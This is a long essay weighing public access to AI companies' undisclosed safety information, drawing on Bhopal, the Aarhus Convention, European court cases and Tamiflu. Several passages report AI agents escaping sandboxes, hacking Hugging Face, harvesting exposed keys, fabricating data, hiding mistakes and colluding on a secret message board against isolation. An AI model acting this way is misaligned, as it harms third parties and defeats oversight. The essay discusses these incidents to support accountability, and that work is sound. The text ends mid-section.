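# The case for and against public access to AI companies' unpublished safety information

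## What AI companies know about safety that outsiders do not

Companies that build advanced AI systems collect a large amount of safety information, which is information that bears on whether a system or the company's own conduct could cause serious harm. They test models for dangerous abilities, log misbehaviour, probe their own safeguards and write internal risk assessments. They publish some of this. The rest is non-public, meaning that the company and perhaps a regulator or contractor know it, but nobody else can get it by asking.

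The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, shaped much of the current argument over this unpublished information. Its thirteen signatories, six of them anonymous, were eleven current or former staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two current or former staff of Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the protections work and how large the risks are, yet have only "weak obligations" to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Civil society means the people and groups outside government and the AI industry who scrutinise the industry, including watchdog groups, journalists, academics and unions.

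The signatories did not expect companies to volunteer the information, because companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. In the absence of effective government oversight, that left employees among the few people able to hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet. Whistleblower law was little help, since it mostly protects reports of illegal activity and many of the risks in question broke no law. The signatories therefore asked companies to commit to four things:

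- to make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism in which staff may also raise concerns with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
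- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In their last request, the signatories conceded that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but asked that staff remain free to go to the public until then. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, and that the company backed down only after press coverage. In its reply to the letter, OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline and a board-level safety committee, and warned that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors (Computer Weekly, *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*).

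California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks (a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them) (see American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). US law still imposes no broad duty to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Federal whistleblower bills were pending in August 2026. California protects safety disclosures only at a "catastrophic" level of risk, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

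### Kinds of safety information

Much of the disagreement about disclosure comes from treating safety information as if it were all the same. A test score, a log of a model's misconduct and the address of a data centre carry different risks if published, and they interest different people.

Capability test results show what a model can do, especially in areas such as hacking or biology. Developers publish many of these results in "system cards", documents released with a model. Related tests measure how a model tends to behave. The AI company Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed testing environment, in 1.5% of test runs. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) explains that these were adversarial experiments in which escape was the only way to complete the task. The percentage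 means little without that detail, so the conditions of a test are also part of the safety information.

Records of incidents and near misses are harder for outsiders to get. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. It did not track near misses or vulnerabilities, which often only the companies see.

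In September 2026, outsiders learned of several safety incidents that OpenAI had not made public. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had been writing to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known for weeks. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases. In one, a model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys, then fabricated earnings data when it could not get the real figures. In another, models in training invented missing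 historical data and tried to hide their mistakes.

Even the dates of these cases are unclear from outside. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, say two uploads of files to public websites happened in October and January. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI noticed the uploads long after they happened, and such a delay would be worth knowing about. Ten days later Mills reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. That total includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known real-world harm.

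Information about safeguards covers the filters, monitors and access controls around a model, along with their known failures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites David Rein of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such findings help a company repair its defences but could also help an attacker get past them. The paper separates them from information about alignment training (the methods that shape a model's conduct), which generally exposes no specific weakness.

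A full risk report combines these pieces into an argument. In it, the developer assesses the risks from its models and should explain how it got from the test scores to its conclusion, which a reader cannot tell from the scores alone. There is often a full private version and a public one with passages removed. Anthropic's February 2026 report has a section on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model, or a less capable one, could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section and published two versions of the review, the second in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's public text.

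Training and computing details are the least obviously relevant to safety. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists the dates of a training run, the computing power it will use, the contents of the data, the location of the computing cluster and the capability the company expects. Computing power, data and training time have known statistical relationships with a model's likely ability, so figures that do not fit together would raise questions about the company's forecast. Biological sequence data in the training set would be a reason to examine biological risk more closely. Companies regard much of this information as commercially sensitive because it gives competitors clues about costs and release dates.

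### Internal deployment

The remaining kind of information is about internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model in its own operations, often before or without public release. Outsiders cannot experiment with a model used only inside the company, as they can with a publicly released one, and it may be doing sensitive work. A model that helps with AI research could, if misaligned or compromised, manipulate safety studies, plant vulnerabilities in code or poison its successors' training data.

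Charnock and colleagues specify what developers should disclose about their internal use of AI models. They include any model that performs "privileged tasks", such as writing training code or evaluating other models, whether or not customers can also use it, because they think the danger depends on what the company lets the model do. They sort the information into four categories and argue that disclosure is feasible, pointing to examples of what companies have already made public.

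| Category | Examples of what Charnock and colleagues want disclosed | Examples they give of what is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models exceed public ones in areas such as hacking; what share of the company's internal model use runs on them | Anthropic's benchmark results for its Mythos model before release, including a leap in cyber ability |
| Usage | How long models work without human steering; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | OpenAI's statement that researchers used its Codex model to monitor and debug a training run |
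| Safety mitigations | What monitoring exists; whether the company has tested if a model can consistently fool it | OpenAI's description of how it monitors its internal coding agents |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits; who has access; what it will do about worrying behaviour | Anthropic's 24-hour stress test before wide internal use of Mythos; OpenAI's policy on raising concerns |

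Most items in the published column describe a practice or make a single statement about one model, while several in the missing column are quantities that an outsider could follow over time. It is useful to know that a company monitors its coding agents, but outsiders would learn more about what could go wrong unnoticed if they knew the share of training changes that no human expert has read.

Charnock and colleagues propose a high-level public report, redacted where necessary, and a fuller private one for regulators and trusted evaluators. Companies would update both every 90 days, or whenever internal use changes significantly. Deciding what to make public can be difficult. For example, Charnock and colleagues rank the share of training changes that a human expert reviews among their top four disclosures, and they see minimal downside to providing it. A fuller version would also track the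 defects found. In an appendix, they suggest that this data may belong in private summaries to regulators because it could reveal gaps in oversight, which is also why outsiders would want it.

They also admit that nobody can readily verify such reports without access to the models and the systems around them. They argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because published safety frameworks create a written record that others can later hold against them. This seems optimistic, because a written record embarrasses a company only if an outsider learns what really happened. In the wiki case, that took a group of independent researchers and an old website with a public edit history.

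### Four circles of recipients

Safety information can be available to the company, government, selected outsiders or everyone. The company includes its staff, managers and board, who may disagree about what to do with the information, as the 2024 letter showed. Government includes regulators, national security agencies and state testing institutes. Selected outsiders are the evaluators, academics and others to whom a company or regulator gives access, either by name or after vetting.

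Civil society spans more than one of these groups. An academic who signs a confidentiality agreement joins the selected outsiders, while a reporter or union officer usually sees only what the public sees. Under the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, only governments receive details of training and deployment. Information on risks and mitigations also goes to other developers who contribute their own, and to independent experts in academia and civil society. Those experts must be able to keep the material highly secure, which would exclude most journalists, because their work is to publish. The table of recipients does not include the general public. A company could therefore share information with experts in civil society, as the scheme proposes, and still leave nearly everyone else in civil society no better informed.

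Companies can share safety information with outsiders through publication, restricted access or audits. Publication makes the information available to everyone. Restricted access lets named or vetted outsiders see it under conditions. In an audit, an outsider checks a company's claims against evidence and delivers a judgement, which the public may learn without seeing the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combined all three. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR's published conclusion was that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. The companies approved which non-public facts the public version could contain.

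A leak is a disclosure that the company has not authorised. Under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, is misconduct. The letter's fourth request was, in effect, that workers be protected if they leak as a last resort. A worker who takes a concern to a regulator discloses it less widely, since the information goes to the government and may go no further.

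People use "transparency" for both publishing information and sharing it confidentially with governments, so two people who favour it can disagree about whether journalists should ever see test results. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised "public transparency" about how they manage severe risks. Belfield quotes an exception for anything that would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. More detailed information that the companies could not share publicly was to go to "trusted actors" such as home governments. A company could therefore keep its promise by publishing a summary and giving the substance to officials. Charnock and colleagues likewise use the word for both public system cards and confidential reports to regulators.

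For now, an AI company mostly decides for itself which safety information it owes to which groups. Under OpenAI's reporting framework, as Fried and Sabin describe it, any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. Cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. If colleagues overrule an employee's request to disclose, the employee can appeal to senior leadership, so the appeal stays inside the company. Charnock and colleagues also let developers decide what to make public, until the risks of disclosure are clearer. Belfield says repeatedly that costs and benefits "must be weighed against one another", and wants companies, researchers and civil society to give their views on what counts as commercially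 sensitive. He does not say whose view should prevail when they disagree.

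## The claim of people at risk to be told about it

One argument for public access is that the choice of what to disclose does not belong to AI companies alone, because people have a right to hear about dangers that a company creates for them. It runs as follows:

1. A company imposes a risk of serious harm on people who did not choose it.
2. People have a claim to know about serious risks that others impose on them.
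3. Without that knowledge they cannot protect themselves, object or vote sensibly.
4. So whoever holds the information owes it to them.

A "claim" here is a reason held by the person at risk that others have to answer, though a strong enough opposing reason can outweigh it. The argument does not depend on disclosure making anyone safer overall. A company that hid a grave danger from its neighbours would wrong them even if no accident ever happened.

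### A town beside a chemical plant

Suppose a company stores a poisonous gas in tanks beside a town. Its engineers report that water could leak into a tank and burst it, and the company files the report away. Families keep buying houses across the road. If they knew about the risk, some would move, and others would demand an alarm or vote for a council that would make the company fix the tank.

Most people would agree that the company owes these families at least the report's conclusion. But the claim only covers serious risks, since everyone who drives a car imposes small risks on strangers without having to notify them. It also depends on whether people chose the risk. The plant's workers accepted a dangerous job in return for wages, but they did not accept a fault that their employer hid from them. Users of an AI model are in a similar position to the workers, while a patient whose hospital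 loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack did not choose any of the risk.

Suppose a burst tank would spread the gas around the world. A woman who lives across the road would still have a claim to be told, because she has no less to lose if strangers abroad could die too. Some people would object that a risk to everyone gives nobody in particular a claim to hear about it, but it would be odd if a company could escape its duty by endangering more people. The objection works better where the total harm is large but each person's share is tiny. If a model made fraud slightly more common across a country, each resident would have only a weak personal claim to the test results, and the case for disclosure would have to rest on the public interest. A catastrophe that could kill much of the population is different, because each person's own life is at stake. A company could warn a town by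 putting a letter through every door, but it can reach the whole world only by publishing the information.

Suppose instead that the townspeople can neither move away nor shelter from the gas. They can still protest and vote, and most Americans are in roughly the same position with AI. Someone in Kenya has no vote in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and can only press the Kenyan government to act. If even that were impossible, people could still have a reason to want the information. Many patients want to hear about an untreatable illness so that they can decide how to spend the time they have left. That interest is real, but it would not outweigh serious harm from disclosure as easily as the chance to escape would.

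The report might also be so technical that only chemists could follow it. A resident could then take it to a chemist, a union or a reporter, and she would have good reason to prefer someone the company had not picked. In that case, restricted access to the report could satisfy her claim, provided that the people who read it were free to tell her what they concluded.

### Bhopal and the 1986 Act

Something close to the imagined case happened in Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, an ingredient in pesticides, began to leak from a plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that the gas killed an estimated 3,800 people immediately, most of them in the slum next to the plant. The Indian government reported that the gas had reached more than half a million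 people.

Union Carbide already knew of serious problems at its Bhopal plant. In 1982 a team of its American technicians surveyed the plant and listed at least ten major hazards, including a possible release of toxic material from the methyl isocyanate unit, according to Amnesty International's *Clouds of injustice* (2004). The company's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, had a four-stage emergency plan with public alerts, but people around the Bhopal plant had a loud siren and no emergency plan. One of them, a driver named Ramnarayan Jadav, felt the gas at about 11.30 but stayed put for at least 45 minutes because smaller leaks had always passed, according to *The Bhopal Disaster*, by the Centre for Science and Environment. Those who ran had nobody to tell them which way was safe. Broughton adds that the hospitals did not know exactly which gas it was.

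A page of plain instructions would have covered most of this, and residents could have used it without any expertise. A general warning was not enough. Six months earlier, the journalist Raj Kumar Keswani had described the dangers in a leading Hindi newspaper, under the headline "Bhopal: On the brink of a disaster", but the plant kept operating.

An internal Union Carbide memo of 11 September 1984 also warned that a runaway reaction could cause the storage tanks at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, to fail catastrophically. Congressman Henry Waxman made the memo public in early 1985, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils*. *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat*, in the same newspaper, reported the company's reply that a simple change in procedure had removed the risk. The company said it had "no reason to share" the assessment with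 the managers at Bhopal because the main flaw was a cooling system that could leak water into the tanks, and Bhopal did not use one. Yet Amnesty International's comparison of the two plants lists a cooling system at Bhopal based on brine, which reacts strongly with methyl isocyanate. Until the memo became public, nobody outside the company could question its judgement about who needed the warning.

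Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. It places four main duties on private facilities, as the US Environmental Protection Agency explains in EPA's *What is EPCRA?*:

- They send safety data sheets and an inventory of their hazardous chemicals to state and local emergency bodies and the fire department.
- They immediately report accidental releases of listed substances above a set quantity, and follow up in writing. The emergency bodies must make these reports public.
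- They file a yearly form for each of more than 600 toxic chemicals that they make or use above a threshold.
- If they hold large enough amounts of extremely hazardous substances, they help local committees to prepare emergency plans.

The yearly forms go into a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Private citizens, the EPA and the states can all bring enforcement actions, according to the online guide *EPCRA Statute, Regulations & Enforcement*. A company may keep a chemical's exact identity secret if it justifies the secrecy to the EPA.

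Whether or not the database reduced pollution, it lets people nearby find out what has escaped from a plant. But the EPA's list of required filings includes nothing like the Institute memo, in which a company's own staff described how an accident could happen. The closest equivalent to that memo in AI is the internal risk assessment. Congress could also build the Act around a list of substances that chemists already knew were toxic, but nobody can write such a list for AI models, because companies find out what a new model can do by testing it.

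### The Aarhus Convention

European governments agreed on a more general right in Aarhus, Denmark, on 25 June 1998. The treaty, which the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), has three "pillars": access to environmental information, public participation in environmental decisions, and access to justice. It came into force on 30 October 2001, according to *The Aarhus Convention* (2014), a guide from UNECE, the UN commission that oversaw the negotiations.

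Under the information pillar, anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information "without an interest having to be stated", so a student 1,000 kilometres from a factory has the same right to ask as a person living next to it. The authority normally has one month to answer. It may refuse only on listed grounds, and it must give its reasons and explain how to seek a review. If there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, the authority must give the people who may be affected any information it holds that could help them prevent or reduce the harm, even if nobody has asked for it.

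These duties apply to public authorities and to private bodies that perform public functions. The treaty requires much less of ordinary companies. Governments must set up mandatory systems to get enough information about activities that may significantly affect the environment, but they need only "encourage" the operators to inform the public. People therefore usually get a company's information by requesting it from the government, and an authority may refuse to release material that the company supplied voluntarily and does not want published. An AI treaty with the same rules could leave test results secret because a company had volunteered them.

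The Aarhus Convention itself would do little to help someone asking about AI models, because it covers human health and safety only where the state of the environment affects them. It would cover a data centre's emissions but probably not a model's hacking ability.

### The European human rights cases

The European Convention on Human Rights does not mention industrial danger. People who wanted information about it have had to rely on other rights, and they can bring a case only against a state.

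In *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a complaint by forty residents of Manfredonia, who lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory. An explosion there in 1976 had put 150 people in hospital with arsenic poisoning. Italian law required local officials to tell residents about the hazards and what to do in an accident. The factory submitted its safety report in July 1989, and two ministries adopted conclusions on it in September 1993. The residents had still not received the required information when the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994.

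The residents argued that Italy had violated Article 10, which protects the freedom to receive information. The judges held by eighteen votes to two that Article 10 did not apply. They reasoned that it stops a government from blocking information that someone is willing to give, but does not, in circumstances like these, require the government to collect and distribute information on its own initiative. Judge Jambrek would have applied Article 10 if the residents had first requested specific information. People who did not know that a report existed would find it hard to meet that condition.

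The judges nevertheless found unanimously that Italy had breached Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, because the residents had lacked essential information for judging the risk of staying in the town. Each received 10 million lire. The judges accepted that people need to know about a serious danger to decide how to live, but the ruling gave the residents no remedy against the factory. It also relied on the direct effect of toxic emissions on people living nearby, so it would be difficult to extend to a worldwide risk.

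Six years later the Court connected the same right to the protection of life, in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Experts had reported on 7 May 1991 that methane could explode at a rubbish tip above a slum in the Ümraniye district of Istanbul. Four local councils, the governor and the prime minister's environment office learned of the report within six weeks. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and a landslide of refuse killed thirty-nine people. The judges held that people could in principle rely on the public's right to information under Article 2, which protects the right to life. Turkey had not shown that it gave the residents any information to help them assess the danger.

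Turkey objected that Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case, had knowingly broken the law by living beside the tip, which would mean he had chosen the risk. The judges were not persuaded, because the authorities had let him live there undisturbed, taxed him and supplied him with public services.

They also said that informing the residents would not have cleared the state without practical steps to make the tip safer, such as a system to extract the gas. This bears on the worry that disclosure could replace safety measures. A family that hears about the methane but cannot afford to move has not consented to it. In *Di Sarno v. Italy*, a later case about uncollected rubbish in the Campania region, the Court found that Italy had met its duty to inform people of the risks but had still violated the Convention, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Likewise, an AI company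 does not get anyone's permission to create a danger by publishing a frank account of it.

A more serious objection is that elected governments can hold the information on the public's behalf. Most people have no time to read safety reports, and they elect and pay officials partly to do this for them. But officials had the information in Istanbul and Manfredonia and did not pass it on. A month after the Istanbul explosion, Ümraniye's district council told the press, "We knew it and were expecting it." In Bhopal, according to Broughton, the local government knew of safety problems but hesitated to burden a large employer with strict controls. These examples are not a fair sample, because dangers that officials quietly fix do not lead to court cases. Even so, voters cannot judge how well officials are handling a risk they do not know exists. Government oversight can justify keeping some details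 from the public, but not the existence of a serious danger.

The applicant in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016) was a watchdog group, not a community at risk. It had asked police departments for the names of public defenders and the number of times each had been appointed, and two departments refused. By fifteen votes to two, the European Court of Human Rights held that Hungary had violated Article 10. The judges repeated that Article 10 gives no general right to information held by the state, but said that a right can arise when someone needs the information to exercise freedom of expression. They set out four considerations:

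- whether the person wants the information in order to inform others;
- whether it is of public interest;
- whether the person acts as a public watchdog, a role that can include campaign groups, academics and bloggers as well as journalists;
- whether the information is "ready and available".

Bavitz (2016) notes in *The European Court of Human Rights and Access to Information* that the Court was clearer than ever before about access to information but did not recognise a full right to it. The ruling still helps the public with information that only experts can read, because it lets a watchdog request it on their behalf. A European watchdog might rely on the ruling to request AI test results from a state testing institute, but could not use it to get an incident log held only by a company.

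### What an AI company owes

None of these judgments legally requires an AI company to tell the public anything. But the company's moral duty to do so is at least as strong as that of a government that merely permits the activity, because the company creates the risk and may be the only one that knows about it.

Courts have sometimes imposed duties on dangerous businesses directly. In 1987, after a gas leak from another chemical plant, India's Supreme Court held that a hazardous enterprise owes "an absolute and non-derogable duty to the community" to ensure that its activities harm nobody, as Amnesty International recounts. That duty requires businesses to prevent harm and pay for it, but not to inform people. The 1986 Act is a better precedent because Congress required private companies to report information for the public's use. People who want the same from AI companies will mostly need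 legislation too.

The premises about imposed risk and the need to know hold for AI where the possible harm is grave and the people exposed to it had no say. The conclusion that "whoever holds the information" owes it to those people is too broad. A contractor or junior engineer may have an alarming test result, and it would be strange if each of them had a duty to publish it. The duty falls first on the company that creates the risk, and then on any government that knows about the risk and allows it to continue.

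To protect themselves, object or vote, people at risk need to know what could go wrong, how likely the company thinks it is, what has already happened and which protections are in place. They have a claim to that information, which includes OpenAI's undisclosed wiki incident, but not to everything in the company's files. Instructions for getting past a safeguard, for example, fall outside it. A company may have a good enough reason to withhold even information covered by the claim, but it should then have to give that reason and let someone else review it, as a public authority must under the Aarhus Convention.

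## The argument from independent scrutiny

The claim of people at risk to be told about a danger holds even if telling them changes nothing. A different argument for public access depends on results. It is that outsiders who can see the evidence will catch mistakes that companies and governments miss:

1. A company has reasons to judge its own risks leniently.
2. Regulators who might correct it can be short of staff, too close to the industry or simply wrong.
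3. Outsiders with other incentives find some of the errors that both have missed.
4. They can do this only if they see the evidence.
5. So the evidence should be public.

The first premise does not depend on anyone lying. A team with a release date and a close competitor has a strong incentive to treat an odd test result as noise rather than a warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, recommended a policy of "trust but verify", with ways to check companies' safety claims independently.

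The second premise is easy to overstate. A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British parliament's science committee, asked the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she objected that Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. ARIA is not a regulator, and a conflict of interest does not prove that anyone acted on it. But governments need advice from people who understand advanced AI, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

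### Cotra's case for evidence transparency

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, applies the argument to the risk that people lose control of AI. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims because most are too vague to prove or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests.

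Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. She calls this "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant. She expects three benefits:

- **Companies would learn from each other.** Sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult, so researchers at AI companies read their rivals' public reports to see how they train and monitor models. The reports rarely contain enough detail to copy.
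- **Outside scientists could take part in setting safety standards.** A catastrophe would harm them too, but they gain much less than company staff do from moving fast, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.
- **Other scientists could judge the evaluators.** If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

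Companies could achieve the first benefit without public access by exchanging evidence privately, though Cotra says people have tried this and found it very difficult. The other two require outsiders to see the evidence. Her case is strongest where the science is new. Engineers agree on how to test an airplane wing, so passengers accept a certificate without asking for the stress tests. There is no such agreement on how to test whether a model would resist control, so the public would learn little more from a certificate than that the evaluator was satisfied.

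### Why companies do not volunteer the evidence

A company with safe models might seem to have every reason to publish the proof. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that, under certain conditions, almost every firm would disclose the quality of its products without a law requiring it. This result, known as "unraveling", occurs because buyers treat silence as bad news.

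Suppose five firms have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each firm can prove its score for free or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Buyers know the five scores but not which firm has which, so they value every silent firm at the average score of the silent firms.

- If all five are silent, buyers value each at 60. The firms with 80 and 100 do better by disclosing.
- The three firms still silent now average 40, so the firm with 60 discloses.
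- The last two average 30, so the firm with 40 discloses.
- Only the firm with 20 is still silent, and buyers can now work out its score.

Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that this breaks down if disclosure is costly, for example because it helps competitors. Suppose disclosure costs the equivalent of 25 points, and all five firms start out silent. The firm with 100 discloses, since it keeps 75, which is more than the average of 60. The average of the rest falls to 50, so the firm with 80 discloses and keeps 55. The other three average 40. The firm with 60 would keep only 35 by disclosing, so it stays silent. The unraveling stops there, and buyers cannot tell that firm apart from the firm with 20.

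Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unraveling also fails when outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has tested its product. Suppose that disclosure is free again, but there are five more firms that have never tested their products. Their true scores average 60, and they cannot prove that they have no results to hide. The tested firms with 60, 80 and 100 disclose. The five untested firms and the tested firms with 20 and 40 stay silent, so buyers value each at (5 × 60 + 20 + 40) ÷ 7, or about 51. The firms with 20 and 40 gain nothing by disclosing because buyers cannot tell them apart from the untested firms, and this also gives firms a reason not to test.

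AI companies meet both conditions. Detailed results can help competitors, and outsiders seldom know which tests a company has run or which incidents it has logged. When OpenAI responded to reports about the wiki incident, it did not say what it had known or when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Before those reports, few outsiders could have inferred anything from the company's silence, because they did not know an incident had occurred.

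The theory also depends on an audience that punishes silence. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), people were not suspicious enough of those who stayed silent. Many of the people at risk from AI are not customers, so they cannot punish silence by paying less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not have covered the wiki episode either, and that legislators should expand them.

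### Tamiflu

The argument was tested in medicine over many years, and the test is well documented. Governments stockpiled Tamiflu, an influenza drug made by the Swiss company Roche, in case of a pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. Governments wanted the drug partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia, a belief that Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had supported in 2006.

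In July 2009 a Japanese paediatrician named Keiji Hayashi pointed out a weakness in Cochrane's review. Its conclusion about complications relied on a 2003 paper that pooled ten trials funded by Roche, and only two of the ten had appeared in full in scientific journals. Tom Jefferson, who led the review, asked the paper's authors for the data, and they referred him to Roche.

The reviewers eventually asked for the "clinical study reports", the long documents that drug companies write for regulators about each trial. Roche first offered data under a confidentiality agreement that would have obliged Jefferson to keep the agreement itself secret, and he did not sign it. In December 2009 his team published an update saying it could no longer support the claim about complications. Roche then promised the full reports but sent only parts of them. In 2011 the reviewers used a freedom of information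 request to get partial reports for some trials from the European Medicines Agency, which approves drugs for the European Union. After a public campaign by the *British Medical Journal*, Roche handed over the full reports in 2013, about four years after Hayashi's comment.

Jefferson and colleagues published their findings in April 2014, in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza*. They drew on 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants:

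- Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3.
- It had no clear effect on hospital admissions.
- Patients who took it reported less pneumonia, but the difference was not significant in the trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.
- It caused one extra case of nausea for every 28 adults treated, and one extra case of vomiting for every 22.

Roche rejected the conclusions. A year later Joanna Dobson and colleagues, in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, pooled individual patients' data from nine trials. They found that, among people with confirmed influenza, Tamiflu cut hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6% and reduced chest complications that needed antibiotics. A foundation that had received money from Roche funded the work.

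The two teams disagreed partly about whom to count. Dobson's team focused on patients with confirmed influenza, since the drug cannot help anyone else. Jefferson's team counted everyone treated, because doctors usually prescribe the drug before a laboratory has confirmed the infection, and because the team suspected that the drug affected the antibody test used for confirmation. In 2023 Ryan Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials of outpatients with confirmed influenza and found no clear reduction in hospital admissions.

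People still disagreed about what Tamiflu does after publication, but they could now dispute which patients to count and how to diagnose pneumonia. Before 2009 they could only accept or reject Roche's summary. The case also supports the premise about regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration required the label to say that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications, while the European label reported fewer complications in patients who took it. Both regulators had evidence that the public lacked, so the public could not tell which of them had interpreted it better.

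Restricted access would have been enough for Jefferson if Roche had offered better terms, but it would not have helped Hayashi. Nobody would have thought to put him on a list of approved experts, and he noticed the problem only because Cochrane's review and the 2003 paper were open to any reader. The best reason for step 5 is that an outsider who finds an error is often someone nobody would have picked to look for it.

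### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards turned off.

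OpenAI's announcement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) shows that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were to blame.

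OpenAI disclosed more in stages. In late July it said that the models had also used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on other services, and that the more capable one was a research prototype never meant for release. Fortune (2026) contrasted that seven-bullet-point update with the 23-page account that Hugging Face published at about the same time. In early August OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had coordinated on a secret message board. On 26 August the company published a 37-page technical report.

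OpenAI had also invited Cotra and a second METR researcher to investigate, along with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack.

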